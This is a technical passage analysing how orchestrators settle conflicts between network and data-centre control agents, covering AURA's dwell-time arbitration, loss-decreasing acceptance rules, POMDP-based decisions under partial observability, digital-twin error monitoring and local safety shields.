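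Opposed agents usually have no potential function, but an orchestrator can help by rejecting some of their moves. *Schedulers, Potentials and Weak Potentials in Weakly Acyclic Games* studies games in which, from any starting point, some sequence of individual improvements leads to an equilibrium, although other sequences may cycle. Every such game has a *scheduler* that guarantees the moves will end by forbidding some of them. An orchestrator could act as the scheduler if it forbids the right moves.

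### AURA

*Taming the Agentic RAN* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) describes an orchestrator called AURA that combines a priority order with a dwell time and a deadband. AURA manages one cell with 51 resource blocks and two slices. The quotas q₁ and q₂ limit the blocks each slice may use, and a cap C limits the total to save energy. If the quotas add up to more than the cap, the base station scales both down.

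Two agents act every five seconds. The *service agent* adds two blocks to q₁ when data for slice 1 takes longer than 18 milliseconds to arrive, and two to q₂ when slice 2 receives less than 8 Mbps. When both targets are met with some margin, it moves the quotas back towards their nominal settings. The *energy agent* lowers the cap by two blocks when less than 72 percent of it is in use, and raises it by two when more than 92 percent is in use. The rules are fixed so that any instability comes from the agents' interaction and not from the complexity of an AI model.

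AURA admits a proposal only if it passes three checks:

1. **Feasibility.** After the change, q₁ + q₂ ≤ C ≤ 51, and q₁ is not below a fixed minimum.
2. **Dwell time.** Nobody has changed the same variable in the past eight seconds.
3. **Deadband.** The change is at least one block.

If proposals conflict within the same short window, AURA gives priority to those that restore a missed service target, then to those that serve throughput, then to those that save energy. When it rejects a proposal, it reports to the agent which condition the proposal failed. It needs no model of the network or information about how the agents decide.

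Hashemi Natanzi and Tang chose eight seconds because they estimated the loop delay at about seven. The agents' period accounts for five seconds of that delay and observation for roughly one. Delivering a new setting to the base station took about 0.27 seconds, the only part they measured directly.

Two propositions, each with a short proof sketch, support the design. According to Proposition 1, agents without arbitration will oscillate if their loop gain exceeds 1, and the swing will be at least the step size times the loop delay, measured in periods and rounded up. According to Proposition 2, the changes admitted under AURA eventually stop if the dwell time is longer than the loop delay and the deadband is no larger than the agents' steps. The system then rests within one deadband of a state that satisfies the feasibility limits.

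### Results on the testbed

The testbed ran real 5G software with a simulated radio link and two simulated phones, one per slice. Each run lasted six minutes. After a minute at 15 Mbps per phone, the demand of the first phone twice rose to 22 Mbps for 90 seconds and fell back for 60. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang ran each of four regimes five times. The swings are in resource blocks, and "settled" leaves out the first 40 seconds:

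| | No agents | Service agent only | Both agents, no arbitration | AURA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled swing of q₁ | 0 | 19.0 | 10.4 | 1.4 |
| Settled swing of C | 0 | 0 | 8.4 | 0.4 |
| Swing of C in the second load cycle | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Slice 1 misses its latency target | 82.8% | 81.7% | 84.5% | 92.9% |
| Slice 2 misses its throughput target | 0.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% | 0.3% |

Compared with the unarbitrated agents, AURA kept the settings much steadier and almost eliminated the failures in slice 2. But slice 1, which has the highest priority, missed its target more often under AURA than in any other regime. As in Adamczyk's simulations, arbitration compared least favorably with doing nothing. Switching both agents off would have protected slice 2 about equally well and slice 1 better. AURA's one advantage over fixed settings was a lower cap, at around 44 blocks instead of 48.

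Much of the trouble in slice 1 comes from the testbed, whose simulated link often took longer than 18 milliseconds whichever agents were running. The service agent kept asking for more blocks, but they probably could not have helped. The initial 22 blocks could already carry about 26 Mbps, and the phone never needed more than 22 Mbps. That estimate of capacity is based on a calibration test in which 13 blocks delivered 17 Mbps and 38 delivered 43 Mbps.

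That doesn't explain why AURA did worse than fixed settings. The gap of ten percentage points is about three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely cause. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also ran the network without agents, with the settings fixed at the values where AURA had settled. Slice 1 then missed its target 87.0 percent of the time, which leaves about six points unexplained. They suspect side effects of the running system, such as repeatedly applying settings. But the unarbitrated agents changed the settings far more and still had fewer late readings.

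The failures in slice 2 are puzzling too. They were most frequent with the service agent alone, so they don't require a conflict between two agents. That agent raised q₁ to 48 at most, so if q₂ stayed at 18 or above, scaling both quotas to fit the cap would have left slice 2 with at least 13 blocks. In a test with two phones, 13 blocks delivered 19.1 Mbps, well above the minimum of 8. Uneven quotas sometimes starved one phone because the simulator ran short of computing power, but processor use was much lower in the runs with agents, so the cause is unclear.

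### Did the agents oscillate?

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang present the cap's movement as proof that the interaction destabilises the network, since the cap stayed still when the service agent ran alone. But the service agent cannot change the cap. The experiment needed a fifth regime with only the energy agent, because that agent alone might have moved the cap just as much in response to the changing load.

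The size of the swings doesn't match Proposition 1 either. With steps of two blocks, a period of five seconds and a delay of seven seconds, the cap should swing by at least 2 × 2 = 4 blocks. In the second load cycle, the five unarbitrated runs swung by 0, 2, 0, 2 and 6 blocks, so only one reached the predicted minimum. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang did not measure the gain, so it may have been below 1, in which case the proposition doesn't apply. The average swing also fell from 8.4 blocks over the whole settled period to 2.0 in the second cycle, which looks more like a system coming to rest than a permanent cycle.

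The proof sketch has a gap that could explain this. In the model, a lower cap makes the service agent raise q₁, and a higher q₁ makes the energy agent lower the cap. Under Abdelzaher's sign rule, two minus signs make a positive loop, so each round pushes both settings further in the direction they were already moving. Unless something reverses this, q₁ rises and the cap falls until they reach their limits, where they can stay. The proof shows that the balance point between the agents is unstable and concludes that the system must cycle. That conclusion also requires showing that the system can't settle anywhere else, such as a corner where both variables are at a limit.

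### What kept the system still under AURA?

At the start of each run, the quotas added up to 22 + 18 = 40 blocks and the cap was 48, which left eight blocks spare. AURA settled near q₁ = 26, q₂ = 18 and C = 44. The simplest route to that point takes two changes by each agent:

| | q₁ | q₂ | C | Spare blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 22 | 18 | 48 | 8 |
| Each agent has made one change | 24 | 18 | 46 | 4 |
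| Each agent has made two changes | 26 | 18 | 44 | 0 |

With no blocks spare, AURA has to reject every further increase in q₁ and every further cut in C. Consistent with this, 537 of the 548 rejected proposals failed the capacity limit and 11 failed the dwell time. The deadband could not reject any, because the agents always moved by two blocks. The system therefore stayed steady mainly because the two agents were locked against each other, and a capacity check without a dwell time might have kept it nearly as steady.

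Hashemi Natanzi and Tang attribute most rejections to the energy agent's attempts to lower the cap. But their count doesn't break rejections down by agent, and the service agent probably submitted many of the rejected proposals, since slice 1 was late in 93 percent of readings.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang attribute no rejection to the priority order. AURA applies the order only when proposals conflict, and the early proposals did not conflict because there was room for both a higher quota and a lower cap. Serving the lowest-ranked goal used up half of the spare blocks while the highest-ranked goal was unmet. An orchestrator that ranked goals could have refused to lower the cap until slice 1 met its target. They suggest letting an agent propose a higher quota and a higher cap as one change, which would free the system from the lock.

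### What the convergence proof leaves out

Proposition 2 assumes that every admitted change is based on up-to-date information and brings the system closer to its goals in order of priority. AURA's checks do not ensure either condition.

AURA applies the dwell time to each variable separately, but the agents' decisions depend on several variables. Suppose the service agent raises q₁. One second later, the energy agent can lower the cap, because no agent has changed the cap recently. Its reading predates the change to q₁, so it acts on old information, just as it would without arbitration. To prevent this, a change to any of the three variables would have to start the waiting period for all of them. The wait would also have to exceed the longest possible loop delay, not just a typical one. These changes would slow the system's response, including to urgent problems.

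The proof also assumes that AURA rejects any change that harms a higher-ranked goal, on the grounds that such a change would break one of the limits. But the limits cover only capacity and the minimum for q₁, not the latency or throughput targets, so AURA allows the cap to be lowered from 48 to 46 even if that makes slice 1 miss its latency target. To check these targets too, AURA would have to predict how each change affects them, which requires the kind of model it was designed to do without. It would also need a rule for overload, when no setting meets every target.

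The service agent can also cause oscillation by returning quotas to their nominal settings. Suppose that slice 1 comfortably meets its target with 26 blocks but misses it with 24, and that its nominal quota is 22. The agent lowers the quota from 26 to 24, finds that the target is missed and raises it again. If enough blocks are spare, every change passes all three checks, so the cycle can continue forever at one change every ten seconds. The proof does not cover this case because it requires each change to improve a missed target, and a move back towards the nominal setting does not. To prevent the cycle, the agent would have to lower a quota only when the target will still be met afterwards. Alternatively, AURA could treat closeness to the nominal settings as the lowest-ranked goal and reject any move towards them that harms a higher one.

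With these repairs and a constant load, the argument would work, because each change would improve the result according to one fixed order, and a finite number of settings allows only a finite number of improvements. The end state could still be poor. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang acknowledge that their proposition guarantees a feasible resting point, not an optimal one.

### Accepting a change only if a global measure falls

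A more direct way to guarantee that oscillation ends is to give the orchestrator a single measure of how bad the whole system's state is, and let it accept a change only if that measure falls. No state can then occur twice, so with a finite number of states the changes must stop. *Local Work, Global Progress* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026) builds a protocol on this rule without ranking the agents.

Each agent controls one part of a shared solution and looks for improvements while the other parts stay fixed. The coordinator computes the global measure, or *loss*, for each proposal separately. Two proposals that each lower the loss may raise it when combined, so the coordinator sorts the parts into groups whose members cannot affect one another. It then accepts all the improvements from the group that lowers the loss most in total.

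The rule alone doesn't say how good the final solution will be. For that, Ilin and Richtárik follow the *gap* between the current loss and the lowest possible one through a round:

- The improvements that the agents could make individually add up to at least a fraction μ of the gap.
- The agents find a fraction *q* of those improvements, less an error from their imperfect knowledge of how the parts interact.
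- The coordinator keeps at least 1/κ of what they find, where κ is the number of groups, because the best group is at least as good as the average one.

On average, the gap after a round is therefore at most (1 − α) times the previous gap plus an error term B, where α = μ*q*/κ. Applying this K times gives the theorem:

average gap after K rounds ≤ (1 − α)^K × initial gap + (B/α) × (1 − (1 − α)^K)

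If the agents know exactly how their parts interact, B is zero and the gap shrinks towards zero. Otherwise, the bound on the gap levels off at B/α, however long the agents search.

Ilin and Richtárik tested the protocol on planning routes for nine robots on a 16-by-16 grid. Three copies of the language model GPT-OSS-120B each planned for three robots. The loss was the sum of the robots' arrival times plus 100 for every collision, with a large penalty for robots that never arrived. Agents learned of collisions with other agents' robots after the coordinator detected them. On one of the two test maps, the measurements gave μ = 0.43, *q* = 0.66 and κ = 3, so α was about 0.095, which means that with exact knowledge the average gap would shrink by at least 9.5 percent per round.

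In all 40 runs, the team found plans that delivered every robot without collisions. Its plans averaged 5.9 and 7.2 above the lowest possible loss on the two maps, compared with 12.0 and 19.5 for a single agent that planned for all nine robots. The theoretical bound held in every round but was loose. On a task with 18 robots, it ended at 396, while the actual gap averaged 13.

The acceptance rule could not produce these results without information about the other robots, because rejecting a bad proposal doesn't tell an agent what to propose instead. When Ilin and Richtárik withheld that information, only 2 of 20 runs ended with a safe plan. In many runs, each agent soon had the shortest routes for its own robots and found nothing left to improve, so the plan stopped changing while it still contained collisions. Like AURA's lock, this state was stable but unwanted.

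In one variant, the coordinator combined all the agents' proposals without checking the result, and the plan got worse in about a fifth of the rounds. In another, it checked every combination of the three proposals and accepted the best one, even if the proposals in it interfered with one another. This kept more of the agents' work and cut the search time by about 30 percent compared with accepting only one agent's proposal per round.

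Some states cannot be improved by changing only one part. Ilin and Richtárik call these *single-block traps*, and their theorem excludes them. In the routing experiment, six final plans were traps, all within 3 of the lowest possible loss. In other problems, traps can be much further from the lowest loss. AURA's lock is similar, because slice 1 can get more blocks only if the quota and the cap rise together. Checking combinations of proposals doesn't help when no agent has proposed its half of the joint change.

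Running systems rarely meet the protocol's requirements. In route planning, a program can calculate exactly whether routes collide, and the map doesn't change while the agents plan. The operator of a network or data centre would have to predict each proposal's effect with a model, or try the proposal and reverse it if the measure got worse. Load changes during the trial could make a good proposal look bad. Using a single loss also brings back the problem of choosing weights, such as how many seconds of delay a collision is worth.

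A strict goal ranking can replace the single loss. The orchestrator would accept a change only if it reduces the highest-priority shortfall that it affects, and the same argument shows the changes must end. But a tolerance can break this guarantee if the orchestrator measures it from the current state. In the earlier example with actions X, Y and Z, the orchestrator would move from X to Y and from Y to Z to gain throughput, then from Z back to X to restore latency, and repeat the cycle.

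## What happens when the orchestrator cannot see the whole system?

An orchestrator that accepts only improvements has to recognise an improvement. In a running network or data centre it must judge from incomplete, noisy or late information, a condition called *partial observability*. Its information can fall short in four ways, which hide different kinds of conflict:

| Gap | Example in a server pool | Conflicts it can hide |
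|---|---|---|
| Late measurements | The latest delay reading is seven seconds old | Implicit, because other agents act before the harm shows |
| Noisy measurements | Delay readings jump by several milliseconds for no reason | Implicit, if the harm is smaller than the noise |
| Undeclared effects | An agent that restarts servers also resets their processor speed | All three kinds |
| Wrong model | The orchestrator's table has no link between processor speed and delay | Indirect |

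The orchestrator only has to compare proposals to find a direct conflict, so bad readings and a wrong model don't hide the conflict, although they can lead the orchestrator to settle it badly. An undeclared effect can hide a direct conflict. *PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an rApp that switches off a base station while an xApp adjusts the station's transmission power. Switching off the station sets its power to zero, so both agents control the power even though their declared settings don't overlap.

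Late and noisy readings matter most for implicit conflicts, which an orchestrator can find only by linking a drop in performance to earlier commands. Suppose delay readings have a standard deviation of 3 ms and an implicit conflict adds 1 ms. The average of 36 readings has a standard error of 3/√36 = 0.5 ms, so the orchestrator needs about that many to distinguish the extra millisecond from noise. At one reading every five seconds, this takes three minutes. In that time, two agents that act every five seconds can make 72 changes, any of which might have caused the delay.

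The orchestrator can correct for some late readings because it has a record of its own decisions. If the latest reading shows 68 servers and the orchestrator has approved two more since then, it can count 70. This works for settings such as the number of servers, but the orchestrator needs a model to predict how the two extra servers will affect response times.

### Effects that agents do not declare

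AURA checks each proposal using the effect that the agent declares, so it doesn't detect any other effect the change has. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang suggest comparing declared effects with observed outcomes and isolating agents whose behaviour differs from their proposals, but they have not built this.

Many agents could not declare all their effects even if the operator asked them to. Their developers tested them in isolation, and xApps from different suppliers typically share no information, as Wadud and colleagues note in their QACM paper. Adamczyk adds that some control components are not designed to report how they reach their decisions.

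Brach del Prever and colleagues built PACIFISTA to look for undeclared effects before deployment. It runs each application in a sandbox under several network conditions and records the settings the application applies and how the performance measures change. It uses these records to build a graph of what affects what, then compares the statistics of different applications to estimate how badly they would conflict. The operator sets a maximum tolerable loss and excludes combinations that exceed it.

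In one test, an xApp that maximised throughput delivered a median of about 4 Mbps when run alone, and an energy-saving xApp run alone used about 5 of 50 resource blocks. When both ran together, throughput fell by about half, yet the network used more blocks than under the energy-saving xApp alone. Even xApps with similar goals could reduce users' throughput by 16 percent.

The sandbox has to reproduce the conditions that cause the conflict. When there is little traffic, the throughput xApp also uses few blocks, so the two xApps would appear compatible in a test on a quiet network. *ZODIAC* (2026) describes a harder case, in which each xApp stays within its own limits but the combination breaks a system-wide limit that nobody has written down. For example, two agents might each start servers that draw up to 60 kilowatts from a supply that can carry only 100. Neither agent would overload the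 supply if tested alone.

Testing agents together would reveal this, but the number of tests grows quickly with the number of agents. Twenty agents form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and each would need a test under every relevant load. *ZODIAC* makes the same objection to collecting data by brute force, and notes that operators may have no data from running the applications together.

Another approach is to infer the links from a running network. *Conflict Detection in AI-RAN* (2026) describes a program that learns from measurements which settings affect which performance measures, reconstructs the graph, and searches it for patterns that indicate a conflict. The program doesn't rely on the agents' declarations, but it can learn a link only after the link has affected the measurements. In their survey, Wadud and colleagues found that the field lacks both labelled data for training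 detectors and end-to-end evaluations of implicit conflicts.

### Deciding from a belief

The standard mathematical model of a decision-maker with incomplete information is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or *POMDP*. It consists of:

- a set of states *S*, one of which is the true state at each step
- a set of actions *A*
- the probability *P*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) that action *a* moves the system from state *s* to *s′*
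- a reward *R* for each action and transition
- a set of observations Ω, and the probability *O* of each observation given the action and the state it leads to
- a number of steps *T*, called the *horizon*

A *policy* assigns an action to every possible history of observations. Solving the POMDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward.

The decision-maker does not need to store the whole history. It can keep a *belief* *b*, which gives the probability of each state, and update it after every action *a* and observation *o*:

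b′(s′) = c × O(o | a, s′) × Σ P(s, a, s′) b(s)

The sum runs over all previous states *s*, and *c* scales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1.

*Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray and Zilberstein, 2015) uses the example of a car that monitors whether its driver is tired. An attentive driver becomes tired with probability 0.1 at each step, and the sensor is right 75 percent of the time. Suppose the driver is certainly attentive at the start and a tired driver stays tired. If the sensor indicates tiredness after one step, the probability of a correct alarm is 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 and that of a false alarm is 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225, so the probability that the driver is tired rises only to 25 percent. A second such reading at the next step raises it to 59 percent.

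An orchestrator can treat an overloaded server or a jammed radio cell the same way. A single bad reading may be only weak evidence of either problem, and the orchestrator's belief reflects how weak that evidence is.

### Why separate decision-makers face a harder problem

A *decentralised POMDP* (*Dec-POMDP*) has several agents. Each receives its own observations and chooses its action based on its own history, while the transitions and the reward depend on all the agents' actions together. With one agent, the model is an ordinary POMDP.

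Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, worked out how hard it is to decide whether any policies reach a given expected reward within a horizon shorter than the number of states. For a POMDP, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so a computer can solve it using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, and in at most exponential time. For a Dec-POMDP with two or more agents, it is NEXP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time.

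It follows that no algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP exactly in polynomial time, whether or not P equals NP. If the classes EXP and NEXP differ, as most theorists believe, the worst cases take longer than exponential time. The result holds even if the agents' combined observations would reveal the exact state.

The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a Dec-POMDP. The puzzle is to decide whether tiles of a few types can fill a square board when only certain types may lie next to each other. In the Dec-POMDP, the environment picks two squares at random and reveals one to each agent. Each agent then names a tile for its square without knowing which square the other received. They lose a point if the squares are the same and their tiles differ, or if the squares are neighbours and the tiles don't fit. The agents can be sure of never losing a point only if they both follow the same valid tiling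 of the entire board. Twenty binary digits can specify a board about a million squares on each side, so a short description can produce an enormous puzzle.

A single decision-maker who saw both squares would only need to choose two tiles that fit together. This supports using an orchestrator, but only one that receives the agents' observations and makes all the decisions. If agents send only proposals, the orchestrator doesn't see much of what they observed.

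The result concerns the worst case, so a particular system may be much easier to solve. But a Dec-POMDP assumes that all agents work for one shared reward, and agents with separate goals need a more general model. Even with a single decision-maker, the problem is too large to solve exactly for most real systems, so a practical orchestrator has to approximate.

### Ranked goals under uncertainty

Wray and Zilberstein extended the POMDP to several rewards in order of priority. Their method takes the goals one at a time. For the highest goal, it calculates the expected long-term value *Q* of each action under the current belief. It keeps every action whose value is within η of the best, and the next goal chooses among those:

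A₂(b) = {a in A₁(b) : best Q₁(b, ·) − Q₁(b, a) ≤ η₁}

Here η is the tolerance for one decision. Small losses add up over many decisions, so Wray and Zilberstein derive η from the total loss δ that the operator will accept. Their model discounts each successive step by a factor γ below 1, so a loss of η at every step totals η + γη + γ²η + … = η/(1 − γ). Setting η = (1 − γ)δ keeps this total within δ. With γ = 0.9 and an acceptable total of 10 ms, the tolerance for each decision is 1 ms.

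Without a tolerance, the lower goals would rarely matter under uncertainty. In the earlier example, actions A and B tied because both met the latency target, but now most actions have some chance of missing it. If A has a 1 percent chance of missing the target by 1 ms and B has a 2 percent chance of missing it by the same amount, their expected shortfalls are 0.01 and 0.02 ms. Under a strict order, the orchestrator then chooses A, although B delivers 4 Mbps more.

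For larger problems, Wray and Zilberstein calculate values only for a sample of beliefs. The resulting error grows with the gaps between sampled beliefs, and they subtract it from η. If the error is larger than the tolerance, they set η to zero, but their argument then no longer shows that the total loss stays within δ.

The method was tested on road maps of ten cities. The car could drive itself only on roads with a speed limit above 30 miles per hour. The first priority was a short journey, and the second was to use self-driving wherever possible, especially when the driver was tired. Planning 500 steps on a laptop's graphics processor took about 4 seconds for a section of Austin modeled with 92 states and about 40 minutes for a section of Boston with 2,228.

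Faster hardware would shorten these times, but an orchestrator has many more states to consider. Even ten settings with ten values each have ten billion combinations. The tests don't show how much the tolerance helped, because Wray and Zilberstein did not compare the resulting routes with those from a strict order.

### Why noise upsets a strict order

Under a strict priority order, a small measurement error can make the orchestrator ignore a large difference on a lower-priority goal. Suppose actions A and B from the earlier example both have a latency exactly at the target. The orchestrator should choose B because its throughput shortfall is smaller. Now suppose each latency estimate has an independent error of up to 0.1 ms, equally likely to be positive or negative. The orchestrator counts any latency below the target as a shortfall of zero.

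| Error for A | Error for B | Probability | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | 1/4 | B, because latency ties and throughput decides |
| Positive | Negative | 1/4 | B |
| Negative | Positive | 1/4 | A |
| Positive | Positive | 1/4 | A or B, equally often |

The orchestrator picks the worse action in 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8 of rounds. Since A delivers 4 Mbps less than B, the average loss is 1.5 Mbps. If the errors are also independent from one round to the next, the choice changes between successive rounds with probability 2 × 3/8 × 5/8 = 15/32, almost half the time, even though the agents' goals and the system's true state stay the same.

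More accurate sensors would not help, because the size of the error does not appear in the calculation. An error of a thousandth of a millisecond leads to the same wrong choices. Averaging several readings has the same weakness, although it can make the choice change less often.

A tolerance of 0.2 ms on latency solves the problem. Two errors of up to 0.1 ms each can make equal latencies appear up to 0.2 ms apart, so both actions always pass the first step and the orchestrator chooses between them by throughput. In this example 0.1 ms would be enough, because the orchestrator counts every negative error as zero, but the larger tolerance also covers cases where both actions miss the target.

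With the tolerance, the orchestrator may accept an action whose true latency is up to 0.4 ms worse than the best, if the errors happen to favour it. An action close to the edge of the tolerance will also pass in some rounds and fail in others, so the tolerance only moves the point at which small errors change the outcome. This is still an improvement for most systems, because agents that save energy or capacity tend to cut until they only just meet a target, which leaves more of the available actions near the target than near the edge of the tolerance.

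### When the model of the system is wrong

The COMIX test could not show what happens when the digital twin is wrong. Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced errors into the twin in *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN*.

Two xApps request different transmission powers for one cell. The energy xApp always requests 10 dBm (0.01 watts), and the throughput xApp always requests 46 dBm (about 40 watts). The orchestrator can choose either request or one of 19 values between them, evenly spaced in dBm. It tries to maximise *utility*, the total data rate in Mbit/s minus a weight times the power in watts. More power does not always raise the total data rate, because it also causes interference in neighbouring cells.

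At each step, the orchestrator proceeds as follows:

1. The twin predicts the utility of all 21 values.
2. The orchestrator checks a running average of the twin's past errors. If the average is below 1, it applies the value with the highest prediction. Otherwise, it applies the value that has achieved the highest utility so far in the live network.
3. It measures the utility that results and updates the average to 0.7 times the old average plus 0.3 times the new error.

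Averaging keeps brief, small errors from triggering a switch, but a single error above about 3.3 does trigger one. If the error jumps from zero to a constant 2, the average passes the threshold after two steps. At a constant 1.1 it takes seven steps, and at 1 or less it never passes the threshold.

The simulation had seven cells with six phones each. The researchers made the twin inaccurate by having it overestimate the power of the neighbouring cells by up to 10 dB, a factor of ten. In each run, the twin was accurate for the first ten steps and had the error for the next 30. They used 20 random layouts, six error sizes including zero, and seven energy weights.

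They scored each rule by its *regret*, the difference between the best possible utility and the utility achieved. The table shows regret divided by the difference between the best and worst possible utility, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst. The last column shows how many of two fixed targets each rule met on average. The targets were a data rate of at least 70 percent of the maximum and power of at most 19 dBm.

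| Rule | Regret | Targets met |
|---|---|---|
| Twin with error monitor and fallback | 0.017 | 74% |
| Always the energy xApp's request | 0.046 | 100% |
| Always the midpoint | 0.053 | 50% |
| Always the twin's choice, as in COMIX | 0.159 | 72% |
| Always the throughput xApp's request | 0.665 | 50% |

The monitor helped most when the twin was badly wrong and the best power lay between the two requests. With an energy weight of 0.1 and an error of 10 dB, following the twin gave an average regret of 11.19, in the original units of utility, and a data rate of about 53 Mbit/s. The monitored version had an average regret of 0.55 and a data rate of about 64 Mbit/s. With an energy weight of 1, the monitor helped little because the best power was lower and the twin's error happened to push the choice in that direction.

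Almohammedi and colleagues also tried a gradual version, which moved from the twin's choice towards the best value seen live as the errors grew. Its regret was 0.059, worse than always choosing the energy xApp's request. The total data rate dips at some intermediate powers, so a setting between two good values can perform poorly.

These results come from favourable conditions. The accurate steps at the start gave the orchestrator a good fallback before the twin became inaccurate, and the best power stayed the same throughout each run. The researchers chose the threshold of 1 from five candidates because it did best on the same runs they report. The live network and the twin were the same simulator with one assumption changed, and the measurements had no noise. Noise would add to the measured error even if the twin were accurate, and it would make the fallback less reliable because the highest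 recorded utility might come from a lucky reading.

The monitor checks the twin only at the value the orchestrator applies. If the twin is accurate at the fallback value but wrong elsewhere, the average error falls during the fallback, and the orchestrator returns to the bad value selected using the twin. The error then rises again, and the cycle can repeat.

### What this means for priority orders

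The orchestrator in this study blends two proposals instead of ranking them, so the study does not test priority directly. But two of the rules in the table act as agent rankings would. The xApps conflict at every step, so a ranking with the energy xApp first would always apply its request. That rule did better than following the unreliable twin, while the opposite ranking did worst of all. An agent ranking uses no predictions, so a wrong model cannot affect its choices, but its results depend on whether the operator ranked the right agent first.

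In the table, the monitored twin also has lower regret than always choosing the energy xApp's request, but it met about three quarters of the targets on average, while the energy xApp's request met both every time. An orchestrator that ranked these two goals, with the same targets, would have had no reason to prefer the monitored twin's choices. The twin's regret is lower because the utility formula gives credit for exceeding the data-rate target and has no fixed limit on power.

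A goal ranking needs predictions for every goal, so a wrong model can lead to bad choices, as it did with the twin-based rule. The monitor could help here too, with two changes. The orchestrator would have to track the error for each goal separately, because errors can cancel out in a combined score. If the twin overestimates the data rate by 2 Mbit/s and the energy penalty by the same amount, the predicted utility is exactly right. The fallback would also have to be the action with the smallest measured shortfalls, compared in order of priority. Almohammedi and colleagues did not test this version.

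### Safety limits that each agent can apply alone

An agent that loses contact with the orchestrator has to act on its own observations. In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) give each agent a *shield*, a filter that removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. The agents do not communicate while they run.

A designer first describes which states of the whole system are safe. A program then works out the safe combinations of actions and divides them into a separate list for each agent, so that any choice of one action from each list is safe. Suppose two robots stand on either side of an empty square, and either may enter it, but not both. The program has to allow one robot to enter and make the other wait, even if the first does not need to move, which amounts to a small priority order fixed in advance.

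While the system runs, each shield tracks all the situations that fit its agent's observations so far. It permits only actions on the agent's list in every one of those situations. If no action qualifies, the shield reports a failure.

Yang and Yoshida tested this with robots that moved at random on small grids. Each robot saw the squares within a certain distance and the rough direction of its destination. On a 4-by-4 grid with nine squares blocked, the results with their most permissive shield were:

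| Robots | Sight | Collision | Shield failure | All robots arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No shield | 73% | – | 27% |
| 2 | 2 squares | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| 2 | 1 square | 0% | 0% | 91% |
| 2 | None | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 3 | No shield | 97% | – | 3% |
| 3 | 2 squares | 0% | 2% | 53% |
| 3 | 1 square | 0% | 41% | 26% |

No shielded robots collided in any of the reported settings, including tests with robots that had learned to reach their destinations. But because the shield had a limited view, it often had no safe action to offer. A more cautious shield never failed, but it mostly kept the robots where they were, and all of them reached their destinations in less than 6 percent of runs.

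A shield can partly make up for missing observations by keeping a record of earlier moves. In one example, two robots that see nothing reach their destinations safely because the shield starts from their known positions and prescribes every move. The guarantee against collisions holds only while the real system matches the designer's description of how actions change the state and what each agent can observe.

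Such shields could back up an orchestrator's hard limits when the connection fails. They do not preserve the ranking of goals, since they only rule out unsafe actions and leave each agent to choose among the rest. An operator would also need a rule for when a shield fails. An agent could keep its current setting, but this is not always safe. A robot that stands still can be hit by another, and a server that keeps its current share of power can overload the supply when a neighbour starts up.

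## What happens when conditions, goals or agents change?

Most proofs that an arbitrated system settles assume that conditions, goals and agents stay fixed while it is settling, but they rarely stay fixed in a running system. Traffic may double or a machine may fail. The operator may want one order of goals by day and another at night. Someone may install or update an agent, or an agent may change as it learns from experience.

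The guarantees discussed so far survive such changes to different degrees:

| Guarantee | New load | New order of goals | New or altered agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes under AURA eventually stop | No | No | No |
| Changes stop if each one has to lower a global loss | No | No | Yes |
| Null-space projection brings every error to zero | No | No | No |
| Slow enough switching keeps a system stable | Partly | Partly | Partly |
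| Each xTRUCE decision follows the ranking | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Accepting only improvements prevents any state from recurring, whichever agents make the proposals. But a new load or priority order changes which states count as better, so the system can then return to a state it has left. The slow-switching theorem covers any change that amounts to a switch between regimes, provided each regime is stable by itself and the switches are rare enough. The xTRUCE theorem concerns one decision at a time, so it still holds after every change but doesn't show that successive decisions will settle.

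A guarantee that assumes a constant load is still useful if the load stays constant for longer than the system takes to settle. Under AURA, an agent that acts every five seconds and must wait eight seconds between changes can change a variable only every ten seconds. At two blocks per change, moving a quota by 20 blocks takes ten changes, with 90 seconds between the first and the last. The bursts of load on the AURA testbed also lasted 90 seconds, so an agent that needed 20 more blocks would have received the last of them as the burst ended.

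### Urgent changes behind a timer

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang apply the dwell time to every proposal, however urgent. Suppose an energy agent has just switched off two servers in a pool, leaving 68 that each handle ten requests per second. One second later, demand jumps to 880 requests per second. The latency agent proposes using all 100 servers, but the orchestrator rejects the proposal because the dwell time after the last change has seven seconds left. In those seven seconds, unanswered requests build up at 200 per second, reaching 1,400. With 100 servers, the pool can then reduce this backlog by 120 requests per second, so customers face delays for about another 12 seconds.

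The wait can also go on indefinitely. Suppose the latency agent acts every five seconds, and a cost agent, which removes servers while electricity is expensive, acts 3.5 seconds after it each time. A change by the cost agent at 3.5 seconds locks the variable until 11.5 seconds, so the latency agent's attempts at 5 and 10 seconds fail. The cost agent makes its next change at 13.5 seconds, just before the latency agent's attempt at 15 seconds, and locks the variable until 21.5 seconds. This continues for as long as the cost agent has servers to remove. The latency agent ranks higher, but the orchestrator never applies the ranking because the two proposals never arrive together while the variable is free.

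An orchestrator could prevent this by keeping the rejected proposal and carrying it out as soon as the lock ends, if the need still exists. Each AURA proposal already includes an expiry time, which the orchestrator could use to decide how long to keep it. AURA instead returns the proposal to the agent, which has to try again.

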